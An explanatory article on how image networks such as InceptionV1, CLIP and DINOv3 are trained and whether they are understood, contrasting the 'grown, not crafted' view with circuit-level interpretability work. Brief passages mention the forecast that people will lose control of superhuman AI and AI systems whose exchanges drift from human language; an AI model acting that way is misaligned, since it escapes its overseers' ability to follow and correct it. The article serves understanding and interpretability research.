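# Are image networks trained on internet-scale data understood? Gradient descent, interpretability and safety

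## How image networks are trained and what understanding one could mean

An image network is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it, a list of numbers summarising its content or, in an image generator, a new picture. Such networks sort photographs, help people read tissue slides and satellite images, and process images for chatbots. Programmers write the code that builds and trains a network, but they do not write the rules it uses to tell a cat from a dog. Those rules come from gradient descent, a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's errors are small. Researchers disagree about whether anyone understands the resulting networks, partly because they use the word "understand" to mean several different things.

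### Pixels, weights and layers

A network receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to a small range around zero. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

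A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and uses the sum to produce an output called its activation. In InceptionV1, the activation is zero whenever the sum is negative. Without this rule, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in pixels, each later layer takes in activations from layers before it, and the last layer gives the network's output.

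InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron covers a small window of the picture and the network applies the same weights at every position. Most large image networks today are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and mix information between patches at every layer. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer built at Meta. The model uses patches 16 pixels wide, turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 40 blocks of layers.

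### One step of gradient descent

Training starts from weights with more or less random values, so the first outputs are useless. The designers choose a loss, written L, which is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent then changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w, the gradient, tells how fast the loss rises as w rises, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

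The smallest possible network has one weight w and one input x, and its prediction is wx. Suppose w = 0.5 and x = 2, so the prediction is 1, but the right answer is 3. With squared error as the loss, L = (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2·(wx − 3)·x = 2·(−2)·2 = −8. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05·(−8) = 0.9, the prediction becomes 1.8, and the loss falls from 4 to (1.8 − 3)² = 1.44. A second step takes w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. Each step closes 40% of the remaining distance to w = 1.5, where the loss is zero. The learning rate has to be small, because with η = 0.3 the first step would overshoot to w = 2.9 and the loss would grow to 7.84.

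A large network applies the same rule to all its weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation works out every gradient in one pass backwards through the layers, and the loss is an average over a batch of pictures. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights, and the main phase of its training took a million steps with 4,096 pictures in each. That comes to about four billion pictures and nearly seven quadrillion separate adjustments, none of which a person chose. (Engineers also refine the rule, for instance by carrying over part of the previous step, but the principle is the one in the example.)

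In a larger network, a weight also no longer has a meaning of its own, as it did in the toy example. Adding a second weight v to that example makes the prediction v·w·x. If v is 1, the gradient for w is still −8 and w should rise. If v is −1, the prediction is −1, the gradient for w is +16, and w should fall. The value w = 0.5 therefore has no meaning without v, and in a real network a weight's effect depends on a great many others. There is also more than one right answer, because any v and w whose product is 1.5 give a perfect prediction. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting values.

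Real networks trained in nearly the same way can also behave differently. Szegedy and colleagues trained seven versions of InceptionV1, one of them wider than the rest, and accidentally gave them all the same initial weights. The versions differed in how the software cropped and sampled the pictures and in the order of the pictures. Averaging the seven outputs still cut the error rate from 10.07% to 8.09%, where an error means the right label is not among the five best guesses. Averaging could not have helped if all seven had made the same mistakes.

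### Four things to train a network to do

Gradient descent will lower any loss whose gradient it can compute. What a network learns to represent depends heavily on the task the loss is designed for, and most image networks are trained on one of four kinds of task.

The oldest training objective is predicting labels. People label each training picture with a category, the network assigns a probability to every category, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and about 0.1 if it was 90%. InceptionV1 learned this way to choose among 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photographs. Some of the categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

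Image-text matching does not need a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained at OpenAI. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each caption. Given a batch of N pictures with their captions, the loss falls when the lists for the N true pairs become more alike and the lists for the N² − N false pairs become less alike. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which give over a billion pairings per step, nearly all false. The team had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was far slower. CLIP can classify pictures into categories it never trained on by comparing each picture with the written names of the categories. It matched an earlier network's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's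 1.28 million labelled examples.

Self-supervision, the method of the DINO family, uses neither labels nor text. For DINOv3, the software cuts two large and eight small crops from each picture. A "student" network processes the crops and is trained to match the output for another crop of the same picture from a "teacher" network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's earlier weights. A second term in the loss trains the student to reconstruct the teacher's representations of individual patches. A third term spreads the representations of different pictures apart, which discourages the trivial solution of representing every picture identically.

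Image generators learn by denoising. In the procedure from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the program mixes a training picture x₀ with random noise ε as √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, and the network predicts ε from the mixture. ᾱ sets the share of the picture that survives, from nearly all to nearly none over 1,000 levels. The loss is the squared error between true and predicted noise, the same kind of loss as in the worked example. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

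Current systems often combine these tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a denoising network that works on a compressed version of the picture and receives its instructions through a separate, already trained vision-language model. After the denoising stages, the network is trained further on human preferences. The training task affects what a network is good at. According to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), networks trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, are good at recognising what a picture shows but often perform poorly at tasks that need an answer for every point in it, such as outlining objects. DINOv3 is especially strong at those tasks.

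Some recent systems have no separate image network and feed patches of pixels straight into a transformer that also handles text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares the two designs on pictures of text. The arrangement of the patches barely helped small models without an image encoder predict the words (0.06 units, against 0.70 with an encoder), but public encoder-free models, such as Gemma 4 12B, reach 0.53 to 0.76. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand when both had the same total computing budget. If the single-transformer design spreads, researchers will have fewer self-contained image networks to study.

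### From a million pictures to billions

InceptionV1 was trained on about 1.2 million pictures and has roughly 6.8 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. DINOv2 used about 142 million web images, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Its successor, DINOv3, used twelve times as many, with 1,689 million images chosen from some 17 billion public Instagram pictures. Tencent's team started with more than 10 billion raw images and kept nearly 5 billion to train a generator with over 80 billion weights, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest curated set for an image encoder so far, drawn from Facebook and Instagram. The paper's summary gives its size as over 15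 billion image-text pairs, but the figure after the last filtering step is about 10 billion. The set also includes billions of videos.

| Network | Year | Training task | Pictures | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | Labels | 1.2 million | 6.8 million | Szegedy and colleagues |
| CLIP | 2021 | Image-text matching | 400 million | about 300 million (largest transformer image encoder) | Radford and colleagues |
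| DINOv3 | 2025 | Self-supervision | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion | Siméoni and colleagues |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 2025 | Denoising, on top of a language model | nearly 5 billion | over 80 billion, 13 billion in use at a time | *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* |
| Xray-Visual | 2026 | Filling in hidden patches, then hashtags, then image-text matching | 10 to 15 billion | 2 billion | Mishra and colleagues |

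Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs, when the largest reported datasets had about 10 billion. The extra data made no significant difference on the usual benchmarks. But with the same amount of computation, it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% on a test of guessing where in the world a photograph of a household was taken. Two networks can therefore score about the same on standard benchmarks and still have learned noticeably different things.

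Much of the best-known evidence about how image networks work inside comes from InceptionV1, including studies that trace its circuits neuron by neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) names the Inception architecture among the field's inspirations. InceptionV1 is a sensible place to start because it is small and public. But DINOv3 has about a thousand times as many weights and learned from over a thousand times as many pictures. It is also a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and it was not trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories such as husky and Eskimo dog, which would have shaped its features. A neuron with a clear meaning in InceptionV1 proves that gradient descent can produce such neurons, but it is weak evidence about how many of them a model trained on web images contains. A neuron without a clear meaning in InceptionV1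 is equally weak evidence that such a model contains few. The two networks' training data do overlap a little, since one in ten of DINOv3's training batches consists only of ImageNet pictures.

### Four senses of "understood"

Calling an image network understood may mean that people know how it was made, what its parts respond to, or how those parts produce an output, or that they can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Anyone who has followed the example of the one-weight network understands it in all four ways. They know the training procedure, that the weight settles at 1.5, and that the output is 1.5 times the input, and they can predict that an input of 10 will give 15. With a large network, people can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others.

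*Knowing how it was made* means knowing the training recipe (architecture, data, objective and learning rule). Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. In this sense people understand image networks rather well, though with larger gaps than the remark suggests. Outsiders often lack the recipe. OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, and most replications rely on open substitutes such as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. *i1* (2026), a Princeton paper, criticises the leading image generators with public weights for coming without their training data or full training details.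 It reports more than 300 controlled experiments run to find out which choices matter.

Insiders don't fully know their training data either, because no person has looked through a billion pictures. Developers use other networks to help select them. DINOv3's images came from an Instagram pool that an earlier DINO model had grouped, and Tencent used trained detectors to discard watermarked pictures, collages and AI-generated pictures. Such filters can have unintended effects. Wang and colleagues found that filtering by CLIP scores, a common way to raise quality, reduced the cultural diversity of the data. Even a complete training recipe doesn't explain why it works. Szegedy and colleagues themselves called it questionable whether the quality of InceptionV1 was due to the principles that had guided its design.

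*Knowing what the parts respond to* means being able to attach a description such as "curve" or "dog's snout" to a neuron or another part of the network. To find a description, a researcher can run many pictures through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. This covers only the input side, and Sharkey and colleagues rightly separate what makes a component activate from what it does further on. A neuron that responds to snouts might raise the score for "dog", lower the score for "cat", or make no difference to any output. The description can also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who saw only the pictures such a model classifies correctly could easily choose the description "fish" and miss the role of the fingers.

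*Knowing how the parts produce an output* means being able to follow the computation from the pixels through neurons and weights to the answer, in terms a person can grasp. In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" because all the weights are visible, though their meaning is unknown. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the weights and elementary operations form a complete description of the network, but deny that this description tells anyone how it classifies a picture as a cat. By their demanding standard, a useful account would let a programmer write a powerful image recogniser directly, with no training. A less demanding standard might require only a correct account of how a network detects one kind of object, and much of the later argument depends on how much is enough.

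*Predicting behaviour on new inputs* is the sense closest to practical use, and it does not strictly require the others. A person who has tested a network on thousands of street scenes may forecast its performance on the next thousand without knowing how it works inside. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's average performance across tasks rose smoothly and predictably with the computing power used for training. Wang and colleagues fit curves of the form αx⁻ᶜ + ε to the error rate, where x is the amount of data and α, c and ε are constants that they estimate from finished runs. Such curves predict average performance, but not which pictures the network will get wrong or what it will do with a kind of picture that was not in the test.

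The training of DINOv3 shows that knowing how a network is trained can leave much of its behaviour unexplained. As training went on, the network kept getting better at naming the content of pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking out the objects in them. In the largest model, this ability fell below its early level. The team had written the whole training recipe and had seen a milder form of the decline in DINOv2, but they still had to measure the problem and look at maps of the network's features before they could design a remedy. They added a term to the loss that keeps the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

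We can also predict a network's output without knowing whether that output is right. The one-weight network will answer 15 when the input is 10, but its single training example is not enough to determine whether 15 is the right answer.

Sharkey and colleagues combine several of these senses in their definition. They say we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it does, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. By this definition, correctly predicting behavior from test results alone is not understanding, and neither is drawing a neat diagram that doesn't help anyone predict or change what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their systems have learned. This is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the code is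 undeniably understood, because that claim is about the code used to train a network, not the mechanisms the network learns.

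## The view that trained networks are grown and not understood

Many researchers say that nobody understands trained networks because engineers grow them, much as a gardener grows a plant, rather than building them from a plan. Most of these researchers are discussing language models, but their argument is based on the training method, so if it holds for a chatbot, it also holds for CLIP or DINOv3.

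### A working network without a design

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts trained networks with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer programmed it to, but nobody programs a network's abilities in this way. Engineers choose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm, which Amodei compares to a gardener's water, sunlight, trellis and choice of species. The gardener's choices determine roughly where a plant grows, but its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain even afterwards.

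Gradient descent then sets the weights, guided only by the loss. Two versions of InceptionV1 that assign the same probabilities to the labels for every image have the same loss, even if a person could understand the weights of only one. Amodei writes that neither the way models learn nor the way they work is "optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". The technical reason he gives for why the resulting networks are hard to understand is superposition, which lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. The builders have a network that works but no design to consult when it does something odd.

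Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book predicts that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, contrasts AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also part of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the readable code, which adjusts numbers, from the AI, which is the resulting numbers. They think some engineers object to the claim that nobody understands AI because those engineers take it to mean that nobody understands training, which is false. Soares told the magazine Persuasion that "humans understand the process that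 does the tuning", but not why the tuned machine can hold a conversation.

Describing training as tweaking numbers "by trial and error" is misleading, because backpropagation calculates the direction of every change. Engineers could in principle record each change, but nobody works out the combined effect of the changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as their standard for real understanding. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they write that its engineers could have explained every number in the program and predicted, with some confidence, what changing it would do. They contrast this with a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which the language model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the text that most strongly activated each position in the model and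 trained another AI to summarise it in English. Some of the positions most active on the question had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and among dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When Transluce suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauds the work but adds that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

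### From "not yet" to "never"

Hardly any specialists dispute that today's networks are poorly understood. In 2024 Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on interpreting networks, called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, "strongly seconded" the statement, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said much the same to *Wired* in 2019, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. However, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted under questioning that this was untrue.

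Researchers agree much less about whether the ignorance will last. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, took the most pessimistic position in a talk in October 2024. Xataka quotes him as doubting that people will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they may find some interesting clues. He does not name those reasons in the quoted remark, so it is an experienced researcher's judgement and not an argument that others can check. He hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers by a process people can break down into interpretable parts. Such a system would not help anyone understand an existing network such as DINOv3.

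Amodei, by contrast, wrote in a 2025 essay that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. He fears that very powerful systems will arrive sooner. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still describes training as closer to growing than to building, but he doesn't treat this as a permanent barrier to understanding in either essay.

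Some people who hold this view have estimated how much is understood. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Amodei as saying that people understand maybe 3% of how neural networks work. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. These figures are best read as meaning "very little", because nobody has measured any of this and it isn't obvious what the percentage would be a percentage of.

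Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think the gap between AI's capabilities and people's understanding of it is widening. Horvitz wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of their principles. In June 2026, he and West published an editorial in *Science* on three trends that are making AI harder to understand, which Liu Xia (2026) summarises in *Science: AI's Understanding of Humans Has Begun to Exceed Humans' Understanding of AI*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. First, AI systems increasingly design and optimise other AI systems, in high-dimensional spaces where human intuition fails. Second, they interact in large groups, where their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. Third, they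 learn so much about human behaviour that they may come to understand people better than people understand them. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* quotes the phrase "narrowing window to understand AI", but Horvitz and West think the window is still open. They want developers to prioritise human understanding of AI while pursuing more capable systems.

For image networks, the most important trend is AI designing AI. People who argue that networks are grown usually assume that humans at least wrote the training recipe. If other networks choose the data and tune the architecture, the recipe also becomes harder to understand. This has begun on a small scale: an earlier DINO model helped select the images for DINOv3. The trends towards groups of AI systems that communicate with each other and towards AI that models its users have little to do with what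 an image encoder's weights mean.

### Whether illegibility follows from the training pressure

The usual losses neither reward nor penalize legibility. The two-weight network from the previous section shows what this implies. It predicts v·w·x and should turn 2 into 3, so its loss is (2vw − 3)². An engineer writing it by hand would probably set v = 1 and w = 1.5. Gradient descent on both weights, started at v = 1 and w = 0.5, ends at roughly v = 1.39 and w = 1.08. Each very small step changes v in proportion to w, and w in proportion to v, which keeps v² − w² at its starting value of 0.75. Only one positive pair satisfies this and also has the product 1.5. Starting from v = −1 and w = 0.5 instead gives roughly v = −1.39 and w = −1.08.

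Nobody would have picked those numbers, and the loss doesn't favour rounder ones, but anyone can multiply them to find out what the network does. A designer who wanted round numbers could add a term such as (v − 1)² to the loss, and the first run would then end at v = 1 and w = 1.5. So gradient descent can favour tidy weights if someone adds the right term to the loss, but it is much harder to say what that term should be for a network with billions of weights.

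Amodei's essay contains a better counterexample from real image networks. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in vision models that detect cars and others that detect wheels. They could also see how the two were connected: the car detector combines signs of wheels below the car with other visual signals. Nobody had rewarded the network for having a wheel detector, which presumably developed because wheels are good evidence of cars. When the useful distinctions in pictures are also the ones people make, a network trained for low error can also be legible. Amodei's team then studied language models, which were trained under the same kind of pressure, and found some clear neurons, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

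Even if only a tiny fraction of the weight settings that give a low error are legible, it doesn't follow that training is unlikely to end at one of them. Gradient descent moves in small steps from a particular starting point rather than picking a setting at random. Many weight settings can also implement the same mechanism. Infinitely many pairs of v and w solve the toy problem, and every one of them is the same easy multiplication.

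Learning from data does not fully explain why trained networks are opaque. Horvitz said on the podcast Masters of Scale that researchers used to understand more or less everything about the Bayesian networks that were popular during Horvitz's graduate work. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for a quantity, such as a disease or a symptom, and each arc for a dependence between two of them. A computer can learn the strengths of those dependences from data, and the result is still readable because people chose the nodes. Designers of an image network leave the choice of intermediate quantities to training, which is why a trained network comes without documentation. The training process does not by itself determine how much of the network a patient investigator could document afterwards.

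### Plants, glass boxes and steam engines

Much of the debate relies on analogies. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables instead of evidence. The objection has some force against a forecast of disaster but less against the claim about training, which one can state without comparing networks to plants.

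In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott likes the metaphor of language models being grown because it conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but points out that it doesn't specify what they don't understand. Trott names two gaps. Researchers cannot predict which abilities a model will gain beyond its training task, and they do not know how particular weights produce the abilities it has. Both gaps exist in image networks. For example, DINOv3 was not given object outlines to copy during its self-supervised training, yet its features are very good for outlining objects.

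The comparison to a plant also understates how much control engineers have. They can read every value in a network, save copies of it during training and rerun the training from the same starting point with one thing changed, while gardeners can do nothing equivalent with a plant. The DINOv3 team did something like the last of these when it repaired the network's deteriorating maps of objects. Growth also does not rule out understanding. Biologists know a good deal about how plants work, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists know more about biology than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire AI, treats growth as a clue to how networks work. An October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that if a neuron's meanings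 accumulated during training, researchers may be able to make sense of them by studying the order in which they appeared.

Thomas Fel describes the network as a "glass box", in which nothing is hidden. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also change any weight or activation and see what happens, which gives them far more access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain.

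But visible numbers still need interpreting, as Fel told Harvard University. Reading out DINOv3's 6.7 billion weights at one per second would take more than 200 years and produce only a list of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The physics would be correct but wouldn't explain how the gears work. Experiments on a network's internals can also mislead. Quanta reports that researchers studying language models have found strong evidence that a concept is stored in one place, then altered it by editing another. They have also switched off one component and found that others took over its function. Chris Olah, who started much of this research, has warned that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Networks could still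 be called glass boxes if the features are what can't be observed, since the weights would remain visible. But only people who have the weights can inspect them, which for a closed model means the company that trained it.

Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The Hyperdimensional essay offers the steam engine as a counterexample. People knew for a long time that steam engines worked without knowing the underlying principles, and the effort to find those principles produced thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the founding analysis of how much work heat can yield until 1824. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), Horvitz similarly predicted at MIT in October 2025 that in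 50 years people will see today's transformers as a Franklin stove, an iron fireplace of the 1740s.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes an earlier, less comforting comparison by Horvitz, who called work on AI "a kind of alchemy". It also notes that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had compared AI to medieval alchemy in 1977. Alchemists worked for centuries without reaching the theory they needed, so a successful craft doesn't guarantee that a science will follow soon. AI programs in 1977 were largely handwritten, so the field already lacked a general science when people still designed its individual systems.

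The steam engine comparison blurs those two problems. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but he knew what the piston and valves were for because he had put them there. The builders of an image network lack that knowledge of its neurons, and even a good general theory might not provide it. Thermodynamics describes averages such as temperature and pressure and does not track single molecules. Similarly, the error curves that Wang and colleagues fitted do not identify single mistakes.

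## The view that a network can be reverse-engineered part by part

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out what the individual neurons in image networks are for, which the networks' builders don't know. They spent thousands of hours studying neurons and the weights between them, mostly in InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the network was surprisingly approachable at the level of individual neurons and weights, and proposed a research programme based on three claims.

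### Features, circuits and universality

The first claim is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the layer's neuron activations, such as 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

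Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative. Detailed cases from InceptionV1 support the first two, but their evidence for universality was only anecdotal. Two kinds of low-level feature turned up in several other convolutional networks and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Universality matters because if every network had its own features, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

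One of those two features is the curve. The other is a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side of its window and a smooth pattern on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not expected these neurons and was confused by them at first. People can therefore understand a part of a network even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

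In 2020 researchers had no agreed way to judge an explanation of a network. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, which is to make small, falsifiable claims about a particular network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. Olah described such a test in a talk from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. When the team disabled a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. But a well-tested claim about a dozen neurons covers very little of what the whole network does.

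### How to make a feature visualisation

The weights between two neurons mean little to someone who doesn't know what the neurons respond to. In his talk, Olah compares this to a program whose variables have lost their names. To find out what the neurons respond to, the team used feature visualisation, a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

The method uses the same kind of derivative as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. If a is the activation of the chosen neuron and x is the value of a pixel, every step applies

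x ← x + η·∂a/∂x

to all the pixels at once. The sign is a plus because the aim is to raise the activation, so the procedure is called gradient ascent. Take a neuron that sees two pixels and computes a = 2x₁ − x₂. The derivatives are 2 and −1. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where a = 0.5, one step with η = 0.1 brightens the first pixel to 0.7 and darkens the second to 0.4, and the activation doubles to 1.0. For a neuron deep in InceptionV1, the procedure starts from random noise and repeats the step many times.

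Done this simply, the method produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. Another is to describe the picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and to scale the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy. Some researchers use a second network to keep the picture realistic. The results look better, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network under study.

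Feature visualisation can separate what activates a neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to photographs of dog heads, but so would a snout detector or a fur detector. Its visualisation has a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects the whole head. But a single visualisation can mislead. Another neuron's visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several visualisations of that neuron, optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The photographs that activated this neuron included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

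### From edges to curves to circles

The best-studied circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves. Neurons in the first layers respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine edges into lines and short curves. In layer mixed3b, ten neurons respond to longer curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly to a different orientation. The next layer uses these ten neurons to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

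A neuron in mixed3b that detects longer curves receives the activation of each early curve detector at 25 neighbouring positions, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When both neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point where a longer curve would pass. For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

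A made-up example shows why the negative weights matter. Suppose the path has five points, with a weight of +1 at each for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. A clean curve gives the matching detector an activation of 2 at every point, so the sum is 10. If something hides two of the points, the sum is 6 and the neuron still responds. A curve that bends the other way makes the sum negative, which the network turns into zero. A texture of small curves in every direction activates both detectors equally at every point, so the sum is 10 − 10 = 0. With only positive weights, the neuron would respond to that texture as strongly as to a real curve.

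The same pattern of weights recurs, rotated, in the other curve detectors, so anyone who understands one has largely understood all ten. This account is simplified. Some of the published weight diagrams multiply two stages of the network together and ignore a step between them that sets negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Negative weights serve a similar purpose in a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Some neurons at the end of the circuit take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had found this solution, since a neuron could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

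The car detector described earlier, which looks for car windows above the wheels, feeds into a layer that has no pure car detector. That layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

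### Ten neurons and a handmade copy

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted *Curve Detectors* to the ten curve-detecting neurons in the layer mixed3b. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months, much of which they spent ruling out other explanations. Neuron 379, for example, might have been a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activated it most show clocks. The team traced its activation back to the neurons in the preceding layer and found that the curves in the photographs had caused it.

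Cammarata also sorted over 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. Nearly all the pictures that activated it most strongly contained curves in the right orientation. Weak activations were harder to interpret. The neuron is active only 11% of the time, usually weakly, and clear or imperfect curves account for about 55% of its total activation. The team suspects that much of the rest comes from curves too faint for Cammarata to notice, and it found many such curves when it traced the activations back.

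Other tests used altered or artificial pictures. As the team rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and their colour and brightness hardly mattered. But barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. So "curve detector" is a good description of what these neurons do, but it doesn't predict their exact output.

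The strongest test was to rebuild the curve detectors without training. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues used the algorithm they had inferred from the trained network's weights to set the weights of a new network by hand. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the trained ones do, but they handled colour and texture less well. For one component of an image recogniser, Cammarata and colleagues came close to the understanding Lillicrap and Kording wanted, which would let a programmer write a recogniser directly.

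### CLIP's neurons and the written-label error

The same group then studied a convolutional version of CLIP's image network. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that respond to a subject in almost any form. The best-known one responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to a picture of the word "spider". InceptionV1's face detector, by contrast, hardly responds to drawings or text. The paper compares the CLIP neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

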